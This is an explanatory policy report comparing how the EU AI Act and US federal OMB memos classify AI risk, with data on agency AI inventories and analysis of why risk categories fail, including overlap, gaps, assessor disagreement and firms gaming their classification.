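Small changes in what a system does can change how the Act treats it. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format performs a narrow procedural task, so it can fall outside the high-risk level. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would probably break the ban on emotion recognition at work if it were used to detect nervousness in their voices.

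A tool's risk level under the Act doesn't depend on how well it works. A CV ranker is high-risk whether it has an excellent record or marks down every woman. It is also high-risk whether it ranks five finalists whom a recruiter will meet anyway or rejects most of 200,000 applicants to a supermarket chain.

### Which rules apply now

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the main duties for high-risk systems have not started. These are the dates in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, leaving out the rules on general-purpose models and on supervision:

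| Date | Rules that start to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on intimate images and child abuse material; marking of AI-made content by generators that were already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

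The 2026 regulation postponed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months and those for products by a year, partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

The maker of a CV ranker already on sale before 2 December 2027 can go on selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless its design changes significantly. Makers and users of existing systems meant for public authorities, such as the benefits screener, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

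In December 2026, the "limited-risk" shop chatbot already has to meet transparency requirements, while the special duties for a "high-risk" CV ranker are still a year away. The guide *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the extra time for marking AI-made content did not extend to the other transparency duties, including those for systems that interact directly with people.

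### What the pyramid gets wrong

A system can be at only one level of an ordered scale, but the interviewing chatbot would be at two. It is high-risk, and it also has to meet the transparency duties that the pyramid assigns to limited risk. Gasiola concludes that limited risk is not a level. The transparency duties come from Article 50, which applies alongside the classification, and each duty has its own trigger. Whatever its risk level, a system that talks to people must reveal that it is a machine, and one that generates images or text must mark them as artificial.

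The pyramid also leaves out a level. An Annex III system that qualifies for the exemption is no longer high-risk, but its maker still has to document the assessment and register the system, which makers of minimal-risk systems don't have to do. Gasiola therefore places exempt systems on a separate level between high and minimal, called "non-high risk". The 2026 regulation shortened the registration form for these systems but kept the duty to register.

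The lowest level, "minimal risk", covers every system that matches none of the Act's lists. Its name is misleading too, because it suggests that the risk of these systems has been assessed. If one of them turns out to be dangerous in a particular setting, the Act has no procedure for moving that system to a higher level.

Even two high-risk systems can have different duties. Since the 2026 changes, an AI safety component in a factory machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The Act already treated cars and aircraft similarly. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can remove particular duties where the product's safety law protects people at least as well.

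### The test as a series of yes-or-no questions

Gasiola proposes to replace the pyramid with a binary decision diagram, a flowchart in which every question has two answers and every path ends at one level. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Does the system match a banned practice? If not, go to question 4.
2. Does an exception to the ban apply? If not, the system is illegal.
3. Does the exception exist because the benefits outweigh an excessive risk? If so, the system is high-risk. If it exists because the risk was never excessive, continue.
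4. Is the system a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, and does the product need an outside assessment? If so, it is high-risk.
5. Does Annex III include this use? If not, the system is minimal-risk.
6. Does the system pose a significant risk? If so, it is high-risk. If not, it is "non-high risk".

The diagram leaves out the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models because neither depends on these levels. It matches the law much more closely than the pyramid does, and a company could use it.

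Question 3 is partly Gasiola's own proposal. The Act allows emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons, for example, but does not specify such a system's risk level. Gasiola worries that it could be treated as minimal risk, and so classifies it directly as high-risk. The gap looks small in practice, because Annex III separately lists emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and remote biometric identification, which the main exceptions cover.

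Software that decides which applicants a university admits would normally evaluate them from their personal data. That is profiling, so the software would be high-risk without further assessment. Gasiola discusses the same example but concludes that someone must still assess whether the software poses a significant risk.

The diagram also can't show whether a system matches a description, so someone still has to decide what counts as manipulation, or when preparatory work becomes part of the decision.

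### The case against fixed lists

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, supports risk-based regulation but argues that much of the Act is not risk-based. Ebers's main complaint is that Annex III is a closed list of typical cases, so the Act classifies a particular system without anyone first assessing its actual risk. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, supported the research, which Ebers describes as independent.

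The Act's lists of uses can cover too much or too little. A program that finds duplicates among job applications may fall under Annex III merely because it is used in hiring. Its maker can claim an exemption but has to justify the claim and keep records. By contrast, an AI companion that talks to elderly people in care may affect their mental health, but its maker may have no duties beyond transparency if the companion is not legally a medical device.

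Ebers also objects to how lawmakers drew up the lists, and calls the result "largely arbitrary". The Commission relied heavily on public consultations, which included closed questions with suggested answers, and it admitted that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the member states' governments then added entries with little or no justification. Article 7 gives criteria for changing Annex III, but no official document explains how lawmakers applied them to the original list.

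In *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), Claudio Novelli and colleagues also criticize the Act for sorting systems by broad fields of application and lacking a method for assessing risk in concrete situations. They propose that assessors build realistic scenarios for each system, identify what drives the risk in each scenario, and then weigh the competing values. The supermarket's CV ranker could then receive a higher rating than the one that ranks five finalists.

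The criticism of the lists is largely right about how a system gets its level, but the Act does require makers to assess individual risks later. Once a system is classed as high-risk, Article 9 requires its maker to identify its risks, test it and reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The supermarket's tool should need more work at this stage. Ebers answers that this helps only with systems already on the lists, and that point holds for the AI companion.

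Ebers also exaggerates in saying that the Act ignores the benefits of AI. The criteria for changing Annex III include the size and likelihood of benefits, and the exception for medical uses of emotion recognition makes sense only if lawmakers weighed benefits against risks. However, a company classifying its own CV-ranking tool cannot argue for a lower risk level on the basis of the tool's benefits.

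Ebers's argument also contains a tension. Ebers maintains that violations of fundamental rights can't be ranked from trivial to serious, because conduct is either lawful or unlawful. If so, measuring each system's risk more finely would not help much with discrimination or privacy, and a list of forbidden or restricted uses might protect rights better than a score.

### Could regulators measure the risk instead?

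The EU has published no method for calculating risk. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) examine what measuring risk case by case would involve. They find that probability, severity and the way of combining them can each be interpreted in several ways, so the same system can be placed at different risk levels.

The probability of harm depends on what one counts. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of seriously harming someone in any single conversation, and holds ten million conversations a year, the company should expect about ten serious harms a year, and at least one is almost certain. An estimate of probability also depends on how many cases one checks. A company that checks 300 decisions and finds no harm might report a risk of zero. But if one decision in a hundred were harmful, a check of that size would still find no harm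 about one time in twenty.

Severity has no common unit, so Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking interferences with rights by how serious they are, as courts do when they weigh one right against another.

The ranking also depends on how probability and severity are combined. Suppose system A has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harm that scores 90 out of 100 for severity, while system B has a 1-in-2 chance of a harm that scores 4. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.09 for A and 2 for B, so B looks more than twenty times as risky. A regulator who examines only harms that score above 50 for severity would examine A and ignore B.

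Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly takes this severity-first approach and also weighs the system's purpose and the costs of regulation. Their reading fits the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which applies (with narrow exceptions) however rarely the system makes mistakes. It fits the Article 6(3) exemption less well. They suggest that a low probability of harm can exempt a system from the high-risk level, but the exemption's four conditions concern the system's task, and a CV ranker that profiles people stays high-risk even if its errors are very rare.

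Measurement would also require a limit to measure against. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, whereas aviation engineers work to a limit of one failure per billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. They propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate for each system and that statistical tests check whether the system meets it. This could work for automatic brakes, their test case, but for a CV ranker the authority would first have to decide what counts as a failure and then how many unfair rejections to tolerate.

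### The case for lists

The best argument for lists is that they let companies know their duties in advance. Gasiola explains that a company without this certainty either pays to meet strict rules that may not apply to it or ignores them and risks a fine. A list also treats competitors alike, since two firms selling the same kind of CV ranker get the same risk level even if one has better statisticians.

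Gasiola and colleagues favour measuring risk, but their findings support the argument for listing types of use. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that can choose how to calculate risk pick the method that gives the lowest result. It is much harder for a company to dispute that its program is used to select job applicants.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal relied most heavily on a list of uses. If a system matched a use in Annex III, it was high-risk, and its maker could not argue otherwise. The Parliament and the governments wanted room for individual assessment, which led to the exemption in Article 6(3). The exemption lets the law take more account of particular cases but makes it less predictable, so critics of rigid lists and critics of loopholes can both object to the result.

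The lists have provided less certainty than their defenders might hope. In a 2026 regulation, the European Union acknowledged that the original definition of a safety component was not clear enough for companies to tell whether their systems qualified. Even a company that knows its system's risk level may not know how to comply, because most of the standards are unfinished.

Defenders can also reply that lawmakers can update the list. The new bans support this, because the EU added them in response to the spread of "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. But adding them took a full legislative procedure, and they began to apply nearly two and a half years after lawmakers signed the original Act. Additions to Annex III should be quicker, because a Commission decision takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months, or six if they extend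 the period. However, the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas. Voice-cloning software does not fit any of them well, so moving it to the high-risk level would probably require another change to the Act.

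## What changed when the US government merged two AI categories into one?

In April 2025 the US government replaced its two labels for risky AI in federal agencies, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", with one, "high-impact". Most of the safeguards stayed in place, but agencies no longer have to tell people when AI has contributed to a decision against them, offer them a human alternative, or test whether a system works less well for some demographic groups. The share of uses that agencies label as risky has also fallen, though the merger is only one of several possible reasons.

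The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate, wrote both sets of rules. The rules cover AI that the government uses, with exceptions for national security systems and most research. Unlike the EU's AI Act, they do not regulate what companies sell to the public.

### From two definitions to one

Shalanda Young's memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, created the two categories, rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organisation that significantly affected their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that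 could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

The two labels were categories rather than levels, because neither ranked above the other. Each definition also set a threshold by requiring the effect to be significant. One system could have both labels. The memo listed 14 groups of purposes that agencies had to presume affected safety and 14 that they had to presume affected rights. The entry for medical uses, such as diagnosis and suicide risk assessment, appeared on both lists in the same words.

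OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, replaced this memo. AI is now high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests. These are civil rights and privacy; access to programs such as education, housing and employment; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets. The definition still lists types of harm, but the label doesn't show which type applies. The list no longer includes damage to the environment.

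The safeguards compare as follows. Many of them apply only where practicable or appropriate.

| Safeguard | Rights-impacting (2024) | Safety-impacting (2024) | High-impact (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessment, with independent review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Telling people that a service uses AI | Yes | Yes | No |
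| Feedback from the public | Yes | No | Yes |
| Human review and appeal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Yes | No | No |
| Notice of a decision against someone | Yes | No | No |
| Opting out in favour of a human | Yes | No | No |

The duties to offer human review and to seek feedback used to apply only to rights-impacting AI, but now apply to all high-impact AI. For example, software that enforces export controls was only on the safety list, so a company it wrongly blocked was entitled to human review only if the agency also judged the software to be rights-impacting. The company should now be able to appeal in either case. However, the duty to seek feedback is weaker. Agencies used to have to consult the communities a system affected, and now they only have to give people a way to comment.

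Claimants screened by the benefits program from earlier sections lost protections. Under the 2024 memo, the agency had to check whether the program was less accurate for some groups and tell claimants when its output led to a refusal. It did not have to let them opt out, because the memo exempted fraud detection, which would be of little use if fraudsters could decline it. Claimants can still appeal under the 2025 memo, but someone who doesn't know that a program flagged the claim may not know what to challenge. The change hardly affects the grid controller, because most of the dropped duties never applied to it.

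The 2025 memo still requires impact assessments to describe any data about legally protected groups and any plans to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination, and it says monitoring should detect violations of civil rights law. But agencies no longer have to compare results between groups, and the public can no longer see whether they do. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* found that OMB had removed the question about such disparities from agencies' yearly reports, along with questions about notice, opt-outs and whether a system can act without human intervention.

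Later guidance fills little of this gap. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI* (2025) aims to make the language models that agencies buy truthful and ideologically neutral. According to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, vendors must supply scores from tests of accuracy and bias. But a good score for a general model doesn't show that a benefits office using it treats claimants equally.

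OMB could have merged the labels and kept the notice and opt-out duties by requiring them "when appropriate" for all high-impact AI, as it did with appeals.

### The dispute over "a principal basis"

The merger mainly changed the lists of presumed uses. The 2024 memo already used "principal basis" in its definitions, and it also contained the phrase "control or significantly influence". Some accounts still treat the "principal basis" test as new. In Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), for example, Valerie Wirtschafter contrasts it with a 2024 requirement to report AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes.

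In 2024 an agency had to presume that AI was risky if it significantly influenced one of the listed activities. Only the agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption, by documenting a risk assessment of the particular system, and the officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days. The 2025 list applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, so an official who thinks a system doesn't serve as one can argue that the presumption never applied. Any "appropriate agency official" can now make the finding and send the reasons to the chief AI officer, and OMB receives them only if it asks.

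FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but judged not to be. Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI's output was not a "principal basis" for a decision, and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thinks the phrase makes little technical sense because AI usually informs a person who is part of a larger process, so it is hard to say whether its output is a principal basis for the result. Friedler finds it much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. However, that test could also cover a transcription tool at a benefits hearing.

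Officials applying the current test have reached opposite conclusions. Brookings gives an example from the Department of Homeland Security. Its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, labelled uses "not high-impact" when the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Its border agency, CBP, labelled similar uses high-impact while noting that the output was not the "sole basis". CBP's reading fits the memo better, because an output can be *a* principal basis without being the only one. Two offices of the Justice Department also listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one called it high-impact.

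The most detailed interpretation so far is about hiring, from Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which guides federal hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) argues that whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision depends on what actually justifies the decision. An AI summary of an application is generally not a principal basis if an official reads the application, checks it against the job's requirements and reaches an independent conclusion. If the official merely approves what the AI produced, the AI output is a principal basis. AI that scores and ranks candidates is not necessarily a principal basis either, provided that an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's own answers. Kupor consulted OMB, but these are not OMB's official determinations.

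This reading is sensible, but it makes the label depend on how carefully staff work. A CV-ranking tool is high-risk under the EU's AI Act whoever uses it, while two US agencies could correctly give the same tool different labels. The test also conflicts with the tool's purpose, which is to save time. Spending five minutes on each of 2,000 applications takes an official about 167 hours, and the more of those hours the tool saves, the harder it is to believe that the official reached an independent conclusion. Kupor allows officials to review how the AI derived its scores "in summary form", which saves time but makes real review harder to distinguish from routine approval.

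### What the inventories show

Agencies publish a list of their AI uses each year, called an inventory. The totals below come from Brookings and FedScoop.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported uses | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses labelled rights- or safety-impacting (2024) or high-impact (2025) | 351 | 445 |
| Share of all uses | 16.5% | 12.3% |
| Presumed high-impact but judged not to be | No such category | 110 |

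Reported uses rose by 69%. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the increase as 105% because it starts from the first 2024 count of 1,757, which left out agencies that reported late. The starting point also affects how much the share of risky uses appears to have fallen. The CIO Council's *AI in Action* put that share at about 13% in the first count, and it hardly fell from that figure.

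NASA accounts for much of the growth. It reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use of AI had not changed much. The agency had started to include research projects it had previously left out. Only one of its uses is high-impact. If NASA is excluded from both years, total uses rose by about 51%, and the risky share fell from about 16% to 14%.

To see the effect of the new rules on individual systems, Wirtschafter's Brookings report matched more than 1,000 uses by agency and name from one year to the next. Of these, 207 had carried one of the old labels; 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their label. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including a system that helps FBI field offices triage threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Another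 eight uses, including some in medical diagnosis and billing, gained a label for the first time.

If all 32 had kept their labels, the 2025 share would have been 13.2% instead of 12.3%, so relabelling explains only a small part of the fall among the uses Wirtschafter could match. But 144 of the 351 risky uses from 2024 had no match. Some may have ended, and others may have continued under a new name, with or without a label. Agencies could show which uses ended and which continued by giving each one a permanent identification number. OMB asks for this number, but some agencies leave it out.

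The inventories cannot show how much risky AI the government uses. They exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* also lets agencies report common commercial tools, such as those that draft documents or write code, collectively. Only some offices counted statistical programming languages as AI uses. Each use also counts once, no matter how many people it affects.

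An AI use can be labeled high-impact without having the required safeguards in place. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risks, counting answers such as "in process" as missing. Many agencies had published their inventories in January, before the 3 April 2026 deadline for putting the safeguards in place, so the gaps were not necessarily violations. Around the deadline, several agencies added details, and some removed the high-impact label from some uses.

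### Was one label simpler?

The case for merging is that two labels created extra work for little benefit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presented the single category as part of an effort to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and speed up adoption. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* that agencies would probably find the new system much easier because they had only one decision to make. Having two labels added nothing for a hospital system that assesses suicide risk, for example, because it was on both old lists and its agency had to meet every duty anyway.

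The simplification is smaller than it looks. An agency still has to consider six interests, and the hardest question is still whether the AI is a principal basis for a decision. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found more continuity than change between the two administrations' memos.

There is also little evidence that the old labels slowed adoption. Reported uses tripled from 710 in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024, the year the two labels came in, and then grew by 69% in the first inventory under the single label. The comparison is weak evidence, because clearer reporting rules inflated the growth in both years and the 2024 safeguards became compulsory only that December. But the number of labels was not among the obstacles to adoption that Wirtschafter identified, which were shortages of skilled staff, a cautious culture, slow procurement and budgeting, and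 public distrust.

Critics mainly object to the weaker protections. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compares the two memos for the Federation of American Scientists and concludes that the government moved from preventing discrimination to offering appeals afterwards. One of Langevin's examples is REACH VET, a Department of Veterans Affairs program that predicts which veterans are at high risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. Its model uses race as an input. If the model misses more of the at-risk veterans in one group, appeals would help little, because overlooked veterans receive no decision to appeal. Only a comparison between groups would reveal the problem, and the 2025 memo does not require one.

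Langevin also worries that agencies have more discretion and will use it unevenly, because some have far more expertise than others. This concern is justified for small pilot projects, which the 2025 memo exempts from the minimum safeguards if the chief AI officer approves them. It is weaker for waivers, because the 2024 and 2025 memos both allow them where a safeguard would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Langevin cites this wording as the reason for considering the 2025 standard more permissive.

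The merger also removed information that would have taken almost no effort to keep. The 2024 inventory recorded whether a use affected rights or safety, while the 2025 inventory records only whether it is high-impact. A separate question covers the use's topic, such as health or law enforcement, but not the kind of harm, and agencies often left it blank. OMB could keep the single label and ask agencies which of the six interests each high-impact use affects, since they already have to work that out to apply the definition.

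## When do categories fail?

Asking agencies which interest each high-impact use affects would help only if their answers were reliable. Categories fail in four main ways: a hazard may fit several categories, a hazard may fit none, two assessors may classify the same hazard differently, and a firm may design its product to fall into the category that costs it least. All four have partial remedies. Risk levels share most of these problems and have some others.

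### Where to draw the lines

Facts alone don't determine which hazards belong in the same category. Morgan, Florig and colleagues (2000) argue in *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* that grouping hazards "requires value choices" that can change the resulting ranking. For example, whether scams on pensioners and fake invoices sent to companies belong in one category or two depends partly on whether it matters who loses the money.

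In the table, a government ranks AI hazards by what they cost each year. The figures are invented, and the two lists differ only in how they treat fraud.

| Rank | Fraud as one category | Fraud split into five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fraud, £100m | Power cuts, £60m |
| 2 | Power cuts, £60m | Data breaches, £40m |
| 3 | Data breaches, £40m | Bad financial advice, £30m |
| 4 | Bad financial advice, £30m | Voice-clone calls, £25m |
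| 5 | | Fake investment sites, £22m |
| 6 | | Forged documents, £20m |
| 7 | | Romance scams, £18m |
| 8 | | Fake invoices, £15m |

A minister who can afford to tackle only the top three categories would fund work on fraud under one list but not the other, although criminals steal £100 million either way. Merging categories has the opposite effect. If the government merged data breaches and bad financial advice into "unreliable services", the new category would cost £70 million and rank above power cuts.

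Merging categories can also change which type ranks first among real incidents. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorted about 265,000 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and labelled each by type. The most common narrow type was a lack of capability or robustness, at 19.8%. Fraud and manipulation came third at 11.8%, and false or misleading information fourth at 11.1%. Merging those two into "deception" would create a category of up to 22.8%, which could rank first.

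In *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt notes that air pollution might rank high as a single class of risk, while its parts, such as ozone and carbon monoxide, might be scattered across the list if ranked separately. Hammitt sees no rationale for choosing one way of classifying risks as the right one.

Morgan and colleagues advise most organisations to begin by sorting hazards by what enters the environment, such as a pollutant, or by the event that starts the harm. For AI, that event might be a scam call or a wrong benefits decision. The organisation should then compare several other ways of sorting and adjust its list by borrowing from each. Morgan and colleagues also see value in ranking the hazards several times under different categories. They doubt that agencies have the resources or patience for this, but think outside groups might. An agency can help these groups by publishing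 its most detailed figures, which they can combine into their own categories. If it published only a combined total for voice-clone calls and forged documents, they could not separate the two.

The National Academies' *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011) includes a plan for ranking FDA-regulated products, and takes its criteria for good categories from Morgan and colleagues. Categories should cover every relevant risk without overlapping, and assessors should be able to judge them all on the same attributes. They should also fit the organisation's structure and legal duties, and be few enough to rank, generally 15 to 30.

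These criteria can conflict. The FDA's first list had 28 categories, mostly based on its own centres and legal powers. That suited its staff, but the planning committee noted that some categories were much more specific than others, which could make the ranking less useful.

Who defines the categories also matters. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) found that categories had varied widely in earlier rankings, and developed a method for gathering public input in which experts define and categorise the risks first. This makes rankings easier to compare. But if defining categories involves value choices, the experts make some of those choices before they consult the public.

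Hammitt's solution is to rank actions instead of risks. If checks on bank transfers save £5 for every £1 spent, they keep their place on the list whether fraud is one category or five. But the government must then know what each action costs and how well it works, which takes far more information than ranking the risks.

### Hazards that fit several categories, or none

Risk categories should not overlap, but AI hazards often fit more than one. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 2,863 risks that developers had described when publishing their models, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort them by type. They also tested this method on the AI Risk Repository, whose compilers had sorted its risks by hand. One entry warns that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. GPT-4o put it under misinformation and the compilers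 had put it under discrimination, and both choices are reasonable because the entry names both harms.

Category totals are misleading when categories overlap. Suppose 30 of 100 incidents belong to two categories and the other 70 belong to one, for a total of 130 labels. Adding up the categories counts 30 incidents twice. If 40 of the 100 incidents involve fraud, fraud accounts for 40% of incidents but only 31% of labels.

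The simplest remedy is to allow several labels but count each incident only once. Zhang and colleagues assign each incident to one or more of seven broad domains. A government also needs a lead category for each incident so that one office is responsible for it. Choosing that category by the most serious harm would bring back the problem of comparing unlike harms. Choosing it by the field in which people were using the system is easier, but works poorly for general-purpose models.

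Other hazards fit no category, often because the people who wrote the list did not expect them. Rao and colleagues compared the risks raised by developers and by researchers with 869 recorded incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both groups had underrepresented. The subjects that researchers emphasised, such as governance and threats to human agency, accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. The researchers may still be right to emphasise them, because the incidents came from media reports, and a gradual loss of human control over decisions is less likely to make the news than a scam. A list based on only one of these three sources would have gaps.

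A missing category can also look like a low risk. Konisky combined 39 rankings of environmental health risks by treating any problem missing from a list as posing little or no risk, but warns that organisers may have left some problems out only because another part of government was responsible for them.

The usual remedy is an "other" category, which officials should review regularly. Zhang and colleagues point out that incidents in such a category may be signs of new risks and not just labelling mistakes. If officials write a short description of each incident, they can notice when several are alike and create a category for them. The AI Risk Repository similarly added a seventh category, for the safety failures and limitations of AI systems, to a taxonomy from Google DeepMind. However, changing the list makes it harder to compare one year with the next, so an agency should keep the old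 labels alongside the new ones for a while.

### When assessors disagree

Suppose two agencies each label the same 100 incidents, 60 as fraud and 40 as accidents, and they agree on 80 of them. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have chosen fraud 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and accident 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would have agreed 52% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a share of the most it could:

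κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same 80% agreement can produce a much lower kappa. If each agency labels 90 of the 100 incidents as fraud and 10 as accidents, they would agree on 82 by chance, so agreeing on 80 gives a kappa of about −0.11. All 80 agreements are then on fraud, and none are on accidents.

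For *RiskNet*, two experts labelled each of 2,285 incidents, and a third settled their disagreements. The overall kappa was 0.74. In the example where each agency labels 60 of 100 incidents as fraud, that would mean agreeing on about 88. This is good agreement, but the experts were reviewing labels suggested by an AI model, which probably made them agree more than if they had labelled the incidents without suggestions. A high kappa also doesn't show that the labels are correct, since two experts can make the same mistake.

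### Are types easier to label than levels?

The *RiskNet* experts gave each incident a type and one of the four risk levels associated with the EU's AI Act. *RiskNet* reports only an overall kappa, although separate kappas for types and levels would be the fairest way to compare the two. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well five versions of AI models could reproduce the experts' labels, and the table shows the lowest and highest results.

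| Label | Accuracy | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause: a human or the AI system | 65–82% | 0.28–0.54 |
| Intent: deliberate or not | 71–79% | 0.51–0.58 |
| Timing: before or after release | 91–94% | 0.32–0.58 |
| Risk level: one of four | 50–54% | 0.35–0.40 |

The models were clearly least accurate at labeling risk levels, but the comparison is uneven because there are more ways to be wrong when choosing among four levels than between two causes. A model can also get high accuracy on timing by always answering "after release" if nearly all incidents happen then. The F1 score helps to reveal this because it combines how often a model's labels are right with how many of the correct cases it finds. Four of the five models had higher F1 scores for risk level than for timing, but all five scored higher for intent than for risk level.

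The training results are somewhat stronger evidence that the levels were hard to label. After training on 80% of the experts' labels, the two Qwen models improved from about 65% to over 80% at identifying whether a human or an AI system was the cause. At identifying the risk level, the smaller model improved by three percentage points and the larger one got slightly worse. The experts may have applied the levels inconsistently, or the news reports may have lacked the necessary facts. Under the AI Act, a system's level depends mainly on its intended use, while a news report mostly describes what went wrong. The poor results may therefore reflect the EU's particular levels more than levels in general. The models were from 2025, and newer ones might do better.

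More detailed categories were also harder to assign. The best F1 score was 0.67 for the seven broad domains and 0.58 for the 25 narrower ones. Without training, the models scored about 0.6 on the broad domains but no more than 0.10 on the narrow ones. Detailed categories give officials more information only if people can apply them consistently.

Rao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's categories matched human labels for 84% of 50 sampled risks, and for 83% of the risks in the AI Risk Repository. But when they reviewed their whole catalogue, they judged fewer than 1% of the labels to be wrong. Both findings can be true if many risks fit two categories. Two people labelling such a risk separately may choose different categories, but a reviewer who sees either label is likely to accept it. To measure disagreement properly, an agency should therefore hide the first assessor's label from the second.

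To make the labels more consistent, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o label each risk three times and kept only categories that appeared at least twice. If a model is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will be right at least twice in three attempts about 90% of the time. Repeating the labeling doesn't help when a definition is unclear, because the model may make the same mistake every time. Agencies need definitions with examples of borderline cases, and they should test those definitions on a shared sample before combining their figures.

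Some disagreement will remain because people have different values, and a single final label hides it. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) argue in *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* that decision makers need a "thick description" of a ranking, which shows where the participants agreed and disagreed. They had tried a draft on only three volunteers, but an agency could easily apply the idea to AI incidents by publishing both assessors' labels next to the final one.

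### Firms that choose the cheapest category

A firm has a reason to dispute its category when the category determines its obligations. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add as much as 17% to development costs. Openly breaking the law is risky because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue. This makes "avoision" attractive, meaning conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. The paper describes three places where avoision could happen under the Act.

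| What the firm avoids | How an AI firm might do it | An earlier parallel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The whole law | Add a human reviewer and argue that the system is not autonomous | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals to avoid EU rules on genetic modification |
| Some or all duties, through an exemption | Present commercial work as scientific research or open source | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
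| A stricter category | Change the system or the firm's legal role so that lighter duties apply | Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck |

In one account of the Chrysler case, US environmental rules were less strict for light trucks than for passenger cars, but light trucks faced an import tax. Chrysler avoided the tax by importing the vehicles as passenger cars, then removed the rear seats and seatbelts so that they would count as light trucks under the environmental rules.

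Yew and colleagues present most of the AI strategies as hypotheses, because they found little documented avoision under the Act. The main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so firms have had little reason to try. Some of the strategies look legally weak. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations, so adding a person who reads them shouldn't be enough to escape it. Adding a reviewer seems more promising under the US federal rules, where an official's independent review can keep a tool from counting as high-impact. Yew and colleagues warn that the reviewer may do little to reduce the danger, because people tend to rely too much on AI advice.

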